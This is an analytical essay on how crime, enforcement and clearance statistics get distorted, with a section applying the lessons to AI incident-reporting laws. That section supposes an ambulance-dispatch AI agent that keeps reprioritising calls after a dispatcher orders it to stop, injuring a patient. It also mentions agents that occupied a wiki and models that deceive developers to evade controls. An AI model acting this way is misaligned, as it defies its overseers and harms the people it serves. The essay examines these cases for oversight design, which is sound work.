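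The inquiry concluded that Smith's treatment of subordinates had harmed the department, but it did not find that she had ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*. Smith, who resigned in December 2025, did not speak to the investigators and has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. Newsday (2026) reported that by late July 2026, 11 of the 13 officers were still on leave and two had left the department.

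### What the inspector general tested

In December 2025, Mayor Muriel Bowser asked the city's inspector general to examine the allegations. His office reviewed the department's safeguards but did not test whether its past figures were accurate, because it wanted to avoid repeating the other inquiries. News reports correctly said that the inspector general found no fraud, but his staff had not set out to look for any.

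They found that the safeguards had been weakening for more than a decade. Until about 2013, the department had a Staff Review Unit of civilians and officers on limited duty, who compared the offence listed on each report with the report's narrative. They worked outside the patrol chain of command, could send a report back, and made the final decision in disputes over classification. When the department changed computer systems, it closed the unit and never replaced it, though its written orders still assigned duties to the unit for years. The division responsible for spotting risks inside the department had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting, even after outside investigations began.

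With the unit gone, the job of catching errors fell to district commanders and their supervisors, who were also accountable for the figures. In August 2025, a supervisor who believed that three emergency calls concerned one event told a dispatcher to record them under a single number. The calls concerned three separate burglaries, and the mistake was discovered only because the dispatcher asked about it. The inspector general's staff presented this as a misunderstanding, and employees told them that such cases were uncommon. However, a supervisor trying to lower the burglary count could have given the same instruction.

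In 30 interviews, staff described a reluctance to raise concerns and said they had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously without fear of reprisal. Some said supervisors steered classifications to fit the crime trends they wanted. The interviewees were volunteers, so their accounts cannot show how often this happened, but they help explain why problems that many people knew about took years to reach an outside investigator.

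The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations and is setting up a new review branch. But it rejected one element, a comparison of emergency calls with the resulting crime reports, saying that call operators are not trained to classify offences. The inspector general replied that he wanted the comparison mainly to find calls that had never led to a report, and asked the department to reconsider.

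### Whether crime in Washington really fell

The evidence still suggests that crime fell. Homicides are hard to hide, and they have dropped every year since 2023. Jeff Asher, an analyst who compiles police data from across the country, told FactCheck.org for *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025) that Washington's murder figures were "very reliable", since they closely followed independent records of shootings and firearm injuries. He thought that the police's public website probably overstated the overall decline in crime, but he doubted that one commander could be responsible, because recorded robberies had fallen at similar rates across the districts. Fox 5 DC's *Pirro says Trump reduced DC crime 'more than originally thought'* noted that even Pirro did not dispute that crime was down.

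The figures since then are harder to interpret. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026) compared the first half of 2026 with the same months of 2025. Homicide fell by 41 per cent and robbery by 20 per cent, but aggravated assault rose by 45 per cent, while it hardly changed in the other cities compared. The Council, a think tank, gave no cause for the rise. More people may have been attacked. But the department had also introduced compulsory training on classifying crimes in February 2026 and restricted editing rights in April, and with 13 senior officers facing dismissal, few officers would have wanted to downgrade an assault. Stricter recording could account for part of the rise, just as it produced an apparent crime wave in Lahore. To find out how much, someone would have to reread a sample of assault reports from both years.

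### The dispute over New York's figures

New York's police have faced similar accusations for more than two decades, and researchers still disagree about how far they are true. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, surveyed retired officers, who no longer had careers to protect. In March 2012 they emailed an anonymous survey to 4,069 retirees and received 1,962 replies, of which 1,770 were usable. They compared officers who retired before the Compstat system began with those who retired under the two mayors who followed. Their analysis suggested that reports were manipulated mainly because of pressure from management and misuse of Compstat. An officer's rank, race, sex and education made no difference.

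A response rate of 48 per cent is good for an email survey, but the officers came from a voluntary register, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. More importantly, the survey measured what officers remembered about manipulation, so it could not show how many reports were wrong or how much correcting them would change the city's crime figures. Eterno and colleagues also cite other evidence, including recordings of supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who would not come to the station. They also note that hospital emergency visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a decline.

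William Bratton, who had introduced Compstat, rejected the charge in a *New York Times* article in February 2010. He was responding to an earlier survey by Eterno and Silverman of retired captains and more senior officers, and he argued that New York's fall in crime was real. He had an obvious stake in Compstat's reputation, but his main point is compatible with the surveys, because crime can fall sharply even if commanders understate the total by a few per cent.

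The most detailed defence of the figures predates both surveys. In *Managing Crime Counts*, Smith and Purtell (2006) examined how the department checked its own data, compared its methods with those of eight other large forces, and judged the figures reliable. They cited a federal study in which New York's police figures closely tracked a survey of victims, and its homicide figures closely tracked the medical examiner's records. However, they relied on written procedures and conversations with senior officers, and acknowledged that they did not watch the department's internal audits or test their accuracy. The New York City Police Foundation, a charity that supports the department, paid for Smith and Purtell's study.

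Eterno and colleagues have good evidence that manipulation occurred, and Smith and Purtell have good evidence that it did not cause the fall in crime. Neither side could establish the error rate, because neither had independently reread the crime reports. The department did not let outsiders do so. In 2005 it even refused Mark Pomerantz access, though he was a former federal prosecutor who chaired the mayor's anti-corruption commission. He resigned after the mayor declined to overrule the police.

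Smith and Purtell also show how much a crime's classification depends on where definitions draw the line. Under New York's rules, someone who scratches another person by throwing a telephone has committed a felony assault, which strikes many officers as absurd. Stealing a suitcase from the kerb is a felony if the contents are worth more than $1,000 and a misdemeanour if they are worth less, so an officer has to estimate the value of items such as two-year-old suits. In the 1970s, the FBI's main crime index included only thefts of property worth more than $50, and investigators found that Washington's police were undervaluing stolen goods to keep thefts out of the index. The FBI responded by counting all thefts, which removed the incentive to undervalue the goods.

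### Where AI incident laws leave room for judgement

Each AI law defines which events companies must report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the term "critical safety incident". Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or emergency services. Providers of advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the AI Office.

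| Law | Who reports, and how fast | What counts | Where discretion lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, within 15 days of discovery | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | "Loss of control", which the law does not define; causation; "materially" |
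| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours | Categories close to California's | The same terms, with less time to establish the facts |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, generally within 15 days, sooner for deaths and some other cases | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | "Serious"; "indirectly"; whether a causal link is reasonably likely |

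The American definitions set high thresholds. California's catastrophic risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If someone steals a model's weights, the numerical values that make it up, the theft counts as a critical safety incident under the first category only once somebody is hurt. The OpenAI agents that occupied a German wiki injured no one, so in California their conduct could count only as deception, and only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company and a regulator could easily disagree in good faith about whether it did.

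The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a wider definition. It covered events such as stolen weights or a critical failure of safety controls if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet suffered that harm. Later amendments brought the act close to California's text, which will probably make New York's first incident count lower than it would have been under the original bill. Because the change was made publicly before any counting began, nobody should mistake the lower count for better safety.

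### One invented incident under three laws

Imagine an ambulance service uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to rank emergency calls. The agent keeps moving calls down the queue after a dispatcher has ordered it to stop. A man having a heart attack waits 25 minutes longer than he should have and survives with permanent heart damage. Suppose the same thing happens in Los Angeles, New York and Lyon.

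In the Los Angeles case, the model's developer has to decide whether this was a loss of control that caused bodily injury. One employee might write that the model kept acting after an operator told it to stop, and that the delay damaged a patient's heart. Another might write that the customer's software failed to pass on a stop command, and that the patient had a serious heart condition when he called. Both accounts could be true, but only the first describes a critical safety incident. The second account omits two elements of the definition, control and causation, much as the Washington burglary reports omitted the reason for the entry.

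New York's law raises the same questions, but the developer has three days to answer them. Doctors may need longer than that to judge whether the delay made the damage worse. A cautious company would report at once and correct the record later, but a less cautious one could justify waiting on the grounds that it had not yet established an incident. New York's duty also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the same injury caused by a smaller company's model would not have to be reported under the act.

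The event is easier to classify in Lyon. Under the AI Act, a system that sets priorities for ambulances is high-risk, and a serious incident includes harm to which the system led "directly or indirectly". Nobody has to prove a loss of control, and permanent heart damage is plainly serious. The company that supplied the dispatch system must report the incident, though a different company may have trained the model. If the system also qualifies as a medical device, however, Article 73 limits its reports to breaches of fundamental rights, and the injury is reported to the medical-device authorities instead. They may handle it well, but a table of AI incidents would omit it.

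So the same injury could produce three reports or none. In each place a company makes the first decision, whereas in Washington the police made it. An AI regulator can downgrade an incident only after that. An official in California could accept the "software fault" version without asking for the system's logs, or decide that a report falls short of the legal definition and leave it out of the annual summary. Nobody has documented an AI regulator doing this. Regulators could make such decisions visible by publishing how many reports they received and how many they accepted, and by keeping the company's original wording whenever an official changes a category.

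### A change to American crash reports

Regulators can also lower a count openly by changing the reporting rule. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human stays responsible. In April 2025, the agency announced a narrower version of this requirement, which took effect on 16 June.

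Under the old rule, companies had to report a crash with driver assistance in use if a vehicle had to be towed, even when nobody was hurt. The new rule requires a report only if the crash involves a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, companies no longer have to report minor crashes that cause no more than $1,000 of property damage, and they have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. The government presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary paperwork.

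If, for example, companies used to report 100 driver-assistance crashes a month, and 30 of those qualified only because of a tow, the new total would be 70, a fall of 30 per cent even though the roads were as dangerous as before. The real effect is harder to isolate because the number of self-driving cars on American roads was growing quickly, which pushes their crash total up while the $1,000 threshold pushes it down. The count could therefore rise after June 2025 even though the narrower definition excludes some crashes, and a fall could be due entirely to that definition.

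An analyst can correct for this by counting only the crashes that both versions of the rule cover, such as those with a death or an airbag deployment, and dividing by the distance driven. Anyone can make that adjustment because NHTSA announced the date and the new criteria, whereas only Washington's police could have made it for thefts relabelled as taking property without right. Even an announced change loses information, though. A crash that requires a tow has often been fairly violent, and a run of such crashes could reveal a fault before it kills someone. The new threshold for self-driving cars also brings back the difficulty of valuing a loss, since a company now has to estimate whether a dented door will cost $950 or $1,050 to repair.

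## Quotas for arrests, inspections and tests

A police commander who wants recorded burglary to fall benefits when officers downgrade reports or leave them out, but the same commander usually wants arrests, traffic tickets and breath tests to rise. An activity quota is a required or expected number of such actions. Officials can meet a quota by choosing quick, certain work over more important work, or by recording work that nobody did. AI oversight bodies are probably more exposed to pressure to raise activity counts than to pressure to keep recorded offences low, because most of the figures they have published so far describe their own activity.

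### Arrest quotas in New York

New York's Compstat meetings at first covered crime figures and arrests for major offences. Silverman and Eterno (2014), in *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al*, describe how the police later added court summonses, street stops and minor violations to the numbers that commanders had to explain.

They also asked retired officers about this pressure in their 2012 survey. Among officers who retired before 1995, 18 per cent recalled high pressure to make arrests, compared with 35 per cent of those who retired between 1995 and 2001 and 49 per cent of those who retired between 2002 and 2012. From the earliest group to the latest, the share who recalled high pressure to stop people in the street rose from 9 to 35 per cent, while the share who recalled high pressure to respect constitutional rights fell from 45 to 36 per cent.

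Silverman and Eterno wrote as expert witnesses for the whistleblower Adrian Schoolcraft, who was suing the city, and recent retirees may simply have remembered the pressure better. The answers also can't show how many arrests were unjustified. But they fit the account of a serving officer, who told a local television reporter in 2010 that commands put out a monthly list of officers who had made no arrest and labelled each a "zero". Raymond Kelly, the police commissioner at the time, was unapologetic and said his department was saving lives.

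### Why checking can drive out difficult work

An officer can drift towards minor arrests without being lazy or dishonest. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) explains why with a simple game between an official and a supervisor.

The supervisor first sets m, the probability of checking the official's work. The official, who knows m, then chooses between idling, sure work and long work. Sure work, such as arresting people who carry drugs, reliably produces a result. Long work, such as building a case against a gang, succeeds with probability p and otherwise stalls. If the supervisor checks and finds no result, the official receives a penalty, z.

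The difficulty is that an official whose gang case has stalled has as little to show as one who spent the shift asleep. The supervisor can't tell them apart and punishes both. On average, the official can therefore expect these payoffs:

- Idling pays ys − mz.
- Sure work pays yg.
- Long work pays yl − (1 − p)mz.

Here ys, yg and yl are what idling, sure work and long work are worth to the official before any penalty. An official who idles incurs the penalty whenever the supervisor checks. An official on a long project incurs it only if the supervisor checks and the project has stalled (the chance of stalling is 1 − p). An official who does sure work never incurs it.

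Setting the payoffs equal, two at a time, gives the levels of checking at which the official changes course:

- Long work overtakes idling at m = (ys − yl) / pz.
- Sure work overtakes long work at m = (yl − yg) / (1 − p)z.
- Sure work overtakes idling at m = (ys − yg) / z.

Suppose an official values idling at 10, long work at 8 and sure work at 5, and the penalty is 10. The table gives the payoffs at three levels of checking, for a long project that will probably succeed and one that will probably stall.

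| Chance of a check (m) | Idling | Sure work | Long work, p = 0.6 | Long work, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 5 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

If the project has a 60 per cent chance of success, the official idles until m reaches 1/3, does long work until m reaches 3/4, and then switches to sure work. Some checking is useful because it moves the official from idling in the patrol car to working on the gang case. With more checking, the official makes minor arrests instead. The official's preferences have not changed, and long work is still worth 8 before penalties, compared with 5 for sure work.

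The result is worse when the chance of success is only 30 per cent. The value of yl stays at 8 to keep the comparison simple, so success must bring a larger reward than before. The official prefers long work to idling only if m is above 2/3, but prefers sure work to long work once m is above 3/7. The official idles until m reaches 1/2 and then switches to sure work, so no level of checking produces long work.

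In general, an official like this one will do long work at some level of checking only if p is greater than (ys − yl) / (ys − yg), which is 0.4 in the example. This condition doesn't depend on the penalty. Doubling the penalty halves the amount of checking needed to get the same reaction, but the official still won't do long work on a project that is too risky to meet the condition.

### Quick fines and hard investigations

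An AI regulator could face the same choice. Suppose an official has time next year for only one of two tasks. The first is to pursue several developers that filed their incident reports late, whose breaches the official can prove by comparing two dates. The second is to investigate signs that a frontier developer left alarming test results out of its reports, which would require the company's internal records, engineers who can interpret them, and lawyers to deal with the company's objections.

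With the payoffs in the example, the official will never choose the difficult investigation if it has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a fine. The official will do nothing if legislators rarely ask about results, and will issue fines for late paperwork if they ask often.

Two features of real investigations make the problem worse than it is in the model. The model has only one check, whereas agencies usually publish figures every year, so an investigation that takes three years adds nothing to the first two annual totals. The count also leaves out some work that benefits the public. An official who spends a year establishing that a company did nothing wrong has learned something valuable, but has no fine to report. Eckhouse makes a similar point about police, since an officer can build excellent relations with a neighbourhood and still have no visible result until a resident helps to solve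 a crime.

Adamson and Rentschler (2021), in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, use a different model to ask how strong such rewards should be. In it, an officer divides a fixed amount of effort between patrolling and investigating, earns a bonus for each crime that ends with somebody punished, and risks a reprimand for punishing an innocent person. Stronger rewards reduce theft at first, because the officer patrols more. Beyond a certain point, the officer neglects investigation, and an interrupted thief is more likely to escape punishment. Theft then rises while the police appear to be solving a larger share of crimes. A regulator cannot use either this model or Eckhouse's to locate that point, because it depends on values that nobody has measured.

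### Evidence from 47 American police departments

Eckhouse also tested whether police behave as the model predicts. Eckhouse used newspapers, police websites and other public sources to find when 55 of the 68 largest American cities adopted Compstat or something similar. Eight lacked enough FBI data, which left 47 departments and 1,081 city-years from 1990 to 2013. The analysis compares each city before and after adoption, and accounts for lasting differences between cities and nationwide changes from year to year.

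After cities adopted Compstat, their police made more arrests for minor offences such as drug possession, vandalism and disorderly conduct. The average increase per city was about 20,000 arrests a year with New York in the data and about 3,500 without it. The smaller figure is 12 per cent of annual minor arrests in a typical city in the study. Minor offences' share of all arrests also rose by 1.3 percentage points.

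Eckhouse describes the increase as "at least" 3,500, but that is the smaller of the two estimates, not a minimum. Its standard error is about 1,800, so the true average outside New York could be from close to zero to about 7,000. The change in the share of arrests is more persuasive because it is more precise and hardly depends on New York.

Eckhouse looked for manipulated records among the reports that police label "unfounded", meaning that they concluded the crime did not happen. The FBI collects the number of these reports, whereas national data do not show when police downgrade a robbery. Eckhouse argues that police can misuse the label most easily for rape, because many people wrongly believe that victims often invent it. On average, police labelled 6.8 per cent of reported rapes unfounded. Adopting Compstat raised that share by 1.9 percentage points, or more than a quarter.

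Some reports really are false, and Compstat might have led police to keep better records of them. Eckhouse therefore ran the same comparison for car theft, which owners sometimes invent to claim insurance, and for murder, which is hard to conceal. Better record-keeping should have changed those figures too. The estimate for car theft was at most a quarter the size of the estimate for rape, the estimate for murder was slightly negative, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. This makes manipulation the more likely explanation, although a change that affected only rape cases, such as new rules for a sex crimes unit, could produce the same pattern.

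Serious crime did not fall, although reducing it was the main reason for adopting Compstat. Eckhouse's estimates are close to zero, though the margin of error is more than 6,000 crimes a year in either direction. This is a little surprising, because the police supplied the crime figures, and widespread downgrading should have lowered them. Perhaps downgrading was small compared with the total, or fuller recording of other crimes offset it.

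The study can't rule out that something else changed when cities adopted Compstat. A new police chief might introduce the meetings and order a crackdown on street disorder in the same month. Eckhouse replies that half of the cities adopted Compstat in 2003 or later, long after the idea of policing minor disorder had spread, and that newspapers mostly covered its adoption as routine modernisation. The method also counts Compstat as either present or absent, so a city with gentle monthly meetings is treated the same as one where chiefs humiliated commanders every week. It partly compares late adopters with cities that already had Compstat, which can give misleading results if the effect grows over time.

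### Breath tests that never took place

Police can meet a quota with real but minor arrests, or they can invent the activity. Roadside breath tests are easy to invent because most drivers are sober, and a negative test leads to no arrest or court case. An invented test also involves no real driver who could complain.

Irish police disclosed in 2017 that their computer system had recorded about 3.5 million breath tests since 2009, while the counters in the testing devices showed only about 2 million. Inquiries into the figures followed an anonymous complaint about police checkpoints that the Road Safety Authority received in 2014. The force's own review attributed the surplus 1.5 million tests to poor systems and training as well as invented figures.

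In the Australian state of Victoria, police announced in 2018 that officers had faked about 258,000 breath tests over five and a half years, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Some officers had blown into the device themselves, and others had covered the hole where the breath goes in. The state's road accident insurer, which helped pay for the testing, had raised concerns. Investigators then searched the devices' data for tests that followed one another too quickly.

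New Zealand's police reported a smaller problem in 2025. They analysed data from their devices, found about 30,000 tests that officers had recorded falsely or in error, and put more than 100 officers under investigation.

The Irish and Victorian cases required different checks. In Ireland, officers could enter a total that had no connection to the devices, so comparing it with the devices' counters exposed the gap. In Victoria, the devices had registered the fake tests, so comparing totals would have found nothing wrong, and investigators had to look at when each test took place.

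### How the SEC counts its cases

The best evidence from a regulator concerns the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Every year it announces how many enforcement actions it brought, and it cites the figures when it asks Congress for money. In *Reporting Agency Performance*, Velikonja (2016) counted fifteen years of these actions again. The recount covered 9,679 actions, according to The Intercept (2015).

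The SEC's enforcement actions rose by 50 per cent, from 503 in the 2000 fiscal year to a record 755 in 2014. Many of these actions repeated earlier ones. In 2013, for example, the SEC sued an Atlanta lawyer for allegedly defrauding customers of at least $5.4 million. It then opened one proceeding to bar him from the securities industry and another to stop him from practising before the SEC. It counted all three in that year's total. Without such repeats, the number of actions rose from 388 to 507, and the peak came in 2009.

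Another 112 of the actions in 2014 concerned companies that had failed to file their regular reports. Most are empty shells that never reply, so the SEC wins by default. It also doesn't need to prove that anyone intended to break the law. The SEC used to bring about ten of these cases a year, but from 2010 it brought more than 100. When Velikonja removed these cases, along with the repeats and the proceedings against people who had disobeyed earlier orders, the total was roughly flat from 2002 to 2014.

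The reported figures also obscured changes in the SEC's enforcement. New cases against brokers declined between 2010 and 2014, but the SEC appeared to have become tougher on brokers after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in the 2009 fiscal year. It reported an average of 121 actions a year against them from 2010 to 2014, compared with 89 a year in the previous decade, and follow-up proceedings made up the difference. The figures could understate increases too. In 2008 the SEC reported a 45 per cent rise in market manipulation cases, when new cases rose by 53 per cent.

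This double counting may not be meant to mislead. Courts rarely impose professional bars in these cases, so the SEC usually needs a separate proceeding to obtain one, and those proceedings protect investors. The SEC also published lists of its actions, which made the recount possible. Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015) reported that the SEC's enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, disagreed with several of the draft study's observations. Even so, the SEC began to report follow-up proceedings separately about a month after the draft circulated.

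Velikonja's evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the count influenced the choice of cases. Before 2013, the SEC brought one or two cases a year under a rule that restricts short selling before a share offering. It brought 23 in 2013 and 30 in 2014, mostly in September, the last month of its fiscal year. In September 2014 it also brought 36 cases over insiders' failure to report their share dealings. None of these cases required proof of intent. Eckhouse's model would predict this timing for officials who need results before the annual count. But the SEC's chair at the time, Mary Jo White, had publicly promised to pursue small violations, and that policy would also produce many easy cases.

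Congress's auditors at GAO later found that the SEC's enforcement division had written procedures for entering cases in its database and checking them, but none for compiling or verifying the statistics in its annual report (*Division of Enforcement Should Document Its Procedures for Generating Public Reports*, 2019). Staff said they checked the figures but could not produce any record of it. The SEC agreed to write down the missing procedures. The auditors did not test whether the data were accurate, and outsiders have found that hard to do. Velikonja explains in *Behind the Annual SEC Enforcement Report* that the SEC does not share its enforcement data, so researchers had to collect cases by hand for a later database covering 2007 to 2017.

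### The SEC's figures under new leadership

In April 2026, the SEC (2026) said that it had misapplied resources in previous years to "run up numbers". It cited 95 actions since the 2022 fiscal year over firms' failure to keep records of staff messages, which brought $2.3 billion in penalties but, in its view, no benefit to investors. The SEC's new leaders were criticising their predecessors, and their criticism also prepared the public for lower totals. In November, the SEC (2026) reported 348 actions for the 2026 fiscal year, down from 456 the year before.

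Better labels have made these totals easier to interpret, and readers no longer have to rebuild the data to find the share of follow-up proceedings. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* divides the 456 actions in 2025 into 69 follow-up proceedings, 84 cases over missing reports and 303 others. In 2026, follow-up proceedings made up 113 of the 348 actions, or about a third, which is close to their share in 2014.

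The SEC's rush to file cases at the end of its fiscal year has continued under new leadership. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that the SEC filed 99 of about 308 actions in September, compared with about 26 a month if they had been spread evenly. The cluster shows that the reporting calendar still affects when the SEC acts, but it does not prove that officials were padding the total, because a deadline can speed up good cases as well as weak ones.

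### Which AI counts invite the same behaviour

No AI oversight body is known to have set its staff a quota, and none has been documented inventing a test or choosing easy cases to raise a total. The risks in the table are inferred from the police and the SEC.

| Count | Easy way to raise it | How hard it would be to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested or evaluations completed | Run short standard tests, or test several versions of one model | Fairly hard when a developer has to provide access |
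| Investigations opened | Open files on weak suspicions, or split one inquiry into several | Easy if the company doesn't know about the inquiry |
| Number of fines | Pursue late or missing paperwork | Very hard, because a company has to receive the fine |
| Total value of fines | Include money that another authority collects or that nobody will pay | Hard, but easy to overstate |

Testers face the choice between predictable work and long, uncertain work most directly. A team that runs a standard set of questions on a new model can be confident of adding one evaluation to the total, while a team that searches for an unexpected way to make the model dangerous may spend months and find nothing. If a minister promised 50 evaluations a year, managers would have good reason to prefer the standard questions.

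Investigations are probably the easiest figure to inflate, because an agency can open one without committing to any further action. The SEC issued about 250 formal orders of investigation a year until 2009 and more than twice as many afterwards, but its enforcement actions did not double. Velikonja could not tell whether the SEC was closing more investigations without result or had changed how it counted them, because the SEC did not report how many investigations led to at least one action. An AI regulator could avoid this uncertainty by publishing that number from the start.

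Fines are harder to fake, but regulators can still drift towards easy cases. Fines for missing California's or New York's incident-reporting deadlines could become the AI equivalent of the SEC's cases against shell companies that had stopped filing reports. Regulators should still enforce the deadlines, because a late report can delay the response to a real danger. But they should not add ten such fines to one fine for concealing a dangerous model and announce eleven enforcement actions.

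The total value of fines can overstate what a regulator itself imposed and collected. Velikonja found that the SEC's figure for penalties included fines that other bodies had imposed and collected, and sums that the SEC had waived because the defendant could not pay. The SEC was more open about this in its results for 2026, which include orders for $752 million in illegal profits and interest but state that $235 million of it counted as already satisfied in a separate case.

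Percentages can be as misleading as totals. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, reported that it cooperated with other authorities in 100 per cent of its investigations. Velikonja found that the agency's method left out every case it had not referred to another authority. An AI regulator could similarly report that it investigated 100 per cent of "priority" incidents if an incident became a priority only when someone started to investigate it.

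### The case for counting activity

Officials whom nobody checks may do very little. In the worked example, the official idles whenever the chance of a check is low, even if a worthwhile project is available. Eckhouse notes that New York's police officers have a slang word, "cooping", for sleeping on duty, and that managers have been trying to stop it for more than a century. Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, accepts that response times and counts of arrests, tickets and stops can help show that police reach calls quickly and work hard, but these measures do not show whether the work does any good.

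An activity count would have helped in New York City, where the department that enforces the law on hiring software rarely looked for violations on its own initiative. If it had published how many employers it inspected without waiting for a complaint, the council could have seen how little the department was doing long before the state audited it. A low number would have been a reason to ask why, though not proof of neglect.

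An AI regulator could also publish its total number of fines without using it to judge individual investigators or set them targets. The US Congress has separated the two for tax collection by forbidding managers to evaluate employees on their enforcement results.

Eckhouse mainly advises supervisors to learn to distinguish stalled work from idleness. In the worked example, suppose the supervisor reads the case file at each check and punishes only officials who have done nothing. Long work is then worth 8 to the official at every level of checking, compared with 5 for sure work. The official stops idling as soon as m rises above 0.2 and never switches to minor cases, even if the project has only a 30 per cent chance of success. But reading a file takes much longer than reading a total, and a supervisor may need technical help to judge whether an investigation of a frontier developer has stalled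 for good reasons.

A regulator can also publicly report work that ended without a penalty. The SEC's results for 2025 mention 1,095 matters that its staff investigated and closed, none of which are among the 456 actions. Publishing this figure gives some credit for investigations that led to no action, but it doesn't show how many of them the SEC was right to close.

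## Cases counted as closed without being resolved

Police forces often present their clearance rate, the number of crimes cleared divided by the number recorded, as evidence of how well they investigate. Many readers take it to be the share of crimes solved, and *Solving Crime, Protecting Communities*, a report from the American think tank R Street Institute, defines it that way. Jackson (2026), in *Local Governments Failing Victims of Sexual Assault*, introduces the clearance rates of Texas cities as a victim's chance of seeing justice done, then adds that a cleared case may never reach trial.

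### The arithmetic of a clearance rate

Suppose a police force records 1,000 crimes in a year and clears 200 of them by arresting someone, so its clearance rate is 20 per cent. It can raise the rate without arresting anyone else by closing cases under an exception, by removing unsolved cases from the total, or by attributing more crimes to suspects it already holds.

| What the force does | Cleared | Recorded | Clearance rate |
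|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests only | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Closes 150 more cases by exception | 350 | 1,000 | 35% |
| Removes 200 unsolved cases from the records | 200 | 800 | 25% |
| Attributes 150 more recorded crimes to suspects already held | 350 | 1,000 | 35% |
| Does all of these | 500 | 800 | 62.5% |

If a force removes a fifth of its recorded crimes, all of them unsolved, its clearance rate rises by a quarter, whatever the starting rate, and it also appears to have less crime. Attributing extra crimes to a suspect raises the rate slightly less if nobody had reported them, because the force must then add them to both recorded and solved crimes. In the example, 150 such crimes would raise the rate to about 30 per cent instead of 35.

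Each of these practices also has a proper use.

### When police may clear a case without an arrest

According to the FBI's *Crime in the United States, 2007* (2008), police clear a crime by arrest when they have arrested at least one person, charged that person and handed the case to a court. They can also clear it by "exceptional means" if they have identified the offender, have enough evidence to arrest and charge that person, and know exactly where that person is, but something outside their control prevents the arrest.

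If a man kills his wife and then himself, for example, detectives may know exactly what happened but have nobody to arrest. Listing the murder as unsolved forever would be misleading. IJIS Institute's *Exceptional Clearance (Data Element) in NIBRS* (2025), a guide to the FBI's newer reporting system, lists five permitted reasons: the offender has died, prosecutors have declined the case, another jurisdiction has the offender in custody, the victim refuses to cooperate, or the offender is a juvenile whom police have not taken into custody. Even with a permitted reason, the case must still meet all four conditions.

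The FBI also distinguishes clearing a case from closing it. A department may close a case for administrative reasons, but that alone does not allow it to count the case as cleared. However, the FBI's published tables for 2007 combined arrests with exceptional clearances, so readers could see that police had cleared 44.5 per cent of violent crimes but not how many of those crimes had led to an arrest.

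### Exceptional clearance in American rape cases

In 2018, journalists counted rape cases cleared by arrest separately from those cleared by exception. According to ProPublica's *Rape clearance data*, the news outlet Newsy requested internal records from every major American police agency that serves at least 300,000 people. More than 60 agencies supplied data, covering over 70,000 cases. ProPublica's *When it comes to rape just because a case is cleared*, published jointly with Newsy and the investigative outlet Reveal, found that nearly half of the agencies had cleared more rapes by exception than by arrest in 2016.

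Baltimore County's police reported clearing 70 per cent of their rape cases that year but made arrests in only about 30 per cent. In Oakland, California, police cleared more than three cases by exception for every one cleared by arrest. About a dozen agencies had at least twice as many exceptional clearances as arrests.

These figures alone do not show how many clearances broke the rules. Many rape victims decide not to go through with a prosecution, which is a permitted reason, and Austin's police chief, Brian Manley, said this explained his city's figures. So the journalists also read hundreds of police reports. In one Baltimore County case, a detective took over a thick file on a man suspected of sexually abusing a child but never interviewed him. After the girl's family stopped answering, the detective wrote to them that he would suspend the investigation, and the department then recorded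 the case as cleared. When reporters asked, the department conceded that it had lacked the evidence for an arrest, so the case had failed one of the four conditions. By then, police in Wisconsin had arrested the man in a case involving another girl. He pleaded not guilty.

Suspending the case would have been allowed and would have taken the detective the same amount of work. The only difference is that a suspended case does not raise the clearance rate.

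### What auditors found in Austin

The best evidence comes from Austin, where outsiders reviewed the police department's cases twice. In 2016, Manley asked the city council for more money and told it that the department's clearance rates for violent crime "far exceed" the national average. The department reported clearing 51 per cent of rapes that year, against 37 per cent nationally, but only 17 per cent of its investigations led to an arrest.

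Sergeant Elizabeth Donegan had supervised the Sex Crimes Unit for nine years. She told ProPublica that a commander had twice told her to change the codes on suspended cases because Austin was below the national average for exceptional clearances. She refused, and the department transferred her in 2011. The next year, the share of rapes cleared by exception rose by more than half. The department said it had corrected cases wrongly marked as suspended. Manley called Donegan trustworthy and described the dispute as a difference of opinion about the rules.

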